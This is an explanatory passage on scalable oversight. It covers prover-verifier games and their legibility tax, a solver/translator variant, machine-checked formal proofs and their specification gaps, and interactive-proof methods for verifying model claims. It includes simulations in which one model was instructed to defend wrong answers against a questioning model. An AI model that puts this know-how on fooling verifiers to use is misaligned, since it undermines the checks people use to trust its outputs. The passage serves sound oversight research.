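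The method also needs a verifier of the right size. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation led to weak provers and garbled solutions. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool over the rounds, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read.

The game made solutions easier to check, but it improved accuracy only about half as much as training on correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the final accuracy at 60% with the game and 80% with training on correctness alone. They propose dividing the work between two models. A *solver* trains only to find right answers, and a *translator* then turns each solution into a form the verifier can check, without changing the answer.

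| Model | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |

The translator gave the same answer as the solver 99.8% of the time, so it kept nearly all of the solver's accuracy. The comparison probably overstates the advantage over the ordinary game, because the ordinary prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may have been another main cause of its low accuracy. The experiment included no human judges, so it doesn't show whether people find the translator's solutions easier to check.

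Both versions of the game need problems with known answers, which is a serious limitation for scalable oversight. Developers would have to hope that a model trained on these problems also writes checkable solutions to problems without known answers, and Kirchner and colleagues did not test this outside grade-school mathematics. Their contractors were also short of time and could probably have solved many of the problems themselves, so they resemble Wen and colleagues' evaluators more than the student pilot.

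### Proofs that a computer can check

In some fields, a program can do all the checking. With a *proof assistant*, someone writes a mathematical claim and its proof in a formal language, and the software accepts the proof only if every step follows from the assumptions by fixed rules. The proof's style doesn't affect the check, and a reader can rely on the result without being able to follow the proof.

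The reader still has to know what the formal claim means. Let $d_a$ and $d_b$ be the distances that air travels above and below a wing, and let $t$ be the time each stream takes. A proof assistant would accept

$$d_a>d_b>0,\; t>0 \;\Rightarrow\; \frac{d_a}{t}>\frac{d_b}{t}$$

This proves that the air above moves faster *if* both streams take the same time. The same $t$ appears on both sides, so the theorem assumes the false premise of the equal transit time explanation. A student who knew only that a computer had verified "the theorem about airflow over wings" might think the explanation had been confirmed.

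Formal proofs about programs have the same weakness, although unlike tests they can cover every possible input. Suppose the requirement for a sorting program is only that its output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and a proof assistant would correctly accept a proof that it does. The requirement should also have included the condition that the output contain the same items as the input.

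Language models can help translate informal arguments into formal ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites Draft, Sketch, and Prove, a method that turns an informal proof into smaller formal goals for a proof assistant to check, but warns that the formal theorem may differ from the original claim. Someone who understands both the subject and the formal language therefore has to compare the theorem with the claim and make sure that the proof relies on no unwanted assumptions. This is usually far less work than checking a long proof, but it still takes an expert, so a nonexpert who relies on a machine-checked proof has to trust whoever made the comparison.

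### Verifying a claim without understanding it

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, by Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, gives conditions under which a person can verify a model's claim without knowing how the model reached it. In computer science, an *interactive proof* is a procedure in which a powerful prover answers a weaker verifier's questions. The classical theory assumes that the verifier never makes mistakes, but Zhang and colleagues allow for them because their verifier is a person.

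Their person chooses checks one at a time, and the model supplies the details. A failed check leads to rejection. Each passed check adds evidence, and the person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold fixed in advance. If a false claim would pass a correctly performed check with a probability of at most $q$, and the person performs the check correctly with a probability of at least $c$, then the false claim passes with a probability of at most

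$$\bar q=1-c(1-q)$$

The evidence starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by $1/\bar q$. If the person accepts a claim only when the evidence reaches $1/\delta$, the chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most $\delta$. To keep that chance at or below 5%, the person uses a threshold of 20.

A person can check a matrix multiplication with much less arithmetic than it takes to do it. Suppose a model gives $C$ as the product of two matrices, or grids of numbers, $A$ and $B$. The person picks a random list $t$ of zeros and ones and compares $A(Bt)$ with $Ct$. If $C$ is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, however convincing the model's explanation is. If the person makes no mistakes in checking, each pass with a new random list at least doubles the evidence that $C$ is right, so five passes are enough to increase it at least 32-fold.

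Other checks provide very little evidence. Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists 100 requirements, such as that a speaker's two sessions must not overlap, and checks them at random. If there is only one conflict, each check has a 1% chance of landing on it. If the organiser performs checks correctly 90% of the time, the schedule must pass 332 checks to reach the same threshold. The organiser may also follow up on suspicious entries, but these checks do not count as evidence unless they also have a known chance of catching an error. If only a fifth of the checks are random, the number needed rises to 1,663. Checking all 100 requirements once would be more sensible.

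The method depends on five conditions.

- The claim is definitely true or false, and it does not change during the review.
- Each check that counts as evidence has a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, however the model answers.
- The person performs each check correctly with a known minimum probability, even if the model presents its answers in a confusing way.
- The person has time for enough checks to reach the threshold.
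- When the claim is true, the model usually provides the information that the check needs.

The limit on false acceptances holds even if the model is dishonest. An unhelpful model, a shortage of time or too many checks can make the person reject true claims, since each check is another chance to make a mistake. In a worked example with 20-by-20 matrices, five random checks limit false acceptances to 3.3%, and the person accepts at least 91% of true claims. Multiplying the matrices in full would be an exact check, but its limit is 6.2% because the person might make a mistake. These figures depend on assumed probabilities of human error, and full multiplication would also meet the 5% target if it were somewhat easier than assumed.

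The paper reports simulations with AI models but no tests with people. In the simulations, one model questioned another about its answers to difficult multiple-choice problems from GPQA Diamond (science) and Humanity's Last Exam (many subjects). The questioner could challenge any part of an answer, but the probability that a check would expose an error was unknown. The table shows how often the questioner accepted the other model's original answer.

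| Questions | Model answering | Model questioning | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | 66.9% | 14.9% | 0.52 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | 25.0% | 32.1% | −0.07 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.5% | 36.9% | 0.37 |

Haiku's questions helped on GPQA Diamond but not on the harder exam, perhaps because Haiku lacked the knowledge to challenge the right points. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend wrong answers on GPQA Diamond, Haiku accepted only 6–9% of them, compared with 14.9% of Sonnet's genuine mistakes. The rate may have been lower because Sonnet had to defend wrong answers to easy questions too.

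The student pilot could question the manual's explanation in the same way, but could not choose checks at random, because there is no complete list of what a correct account of lift must satisfy. Watching the film of the smoke would expose this particular error. If the student checked something else, such as whether faster air has lower pressure, the explanation would pass, and the student could not calculate how much that should count in its favour.
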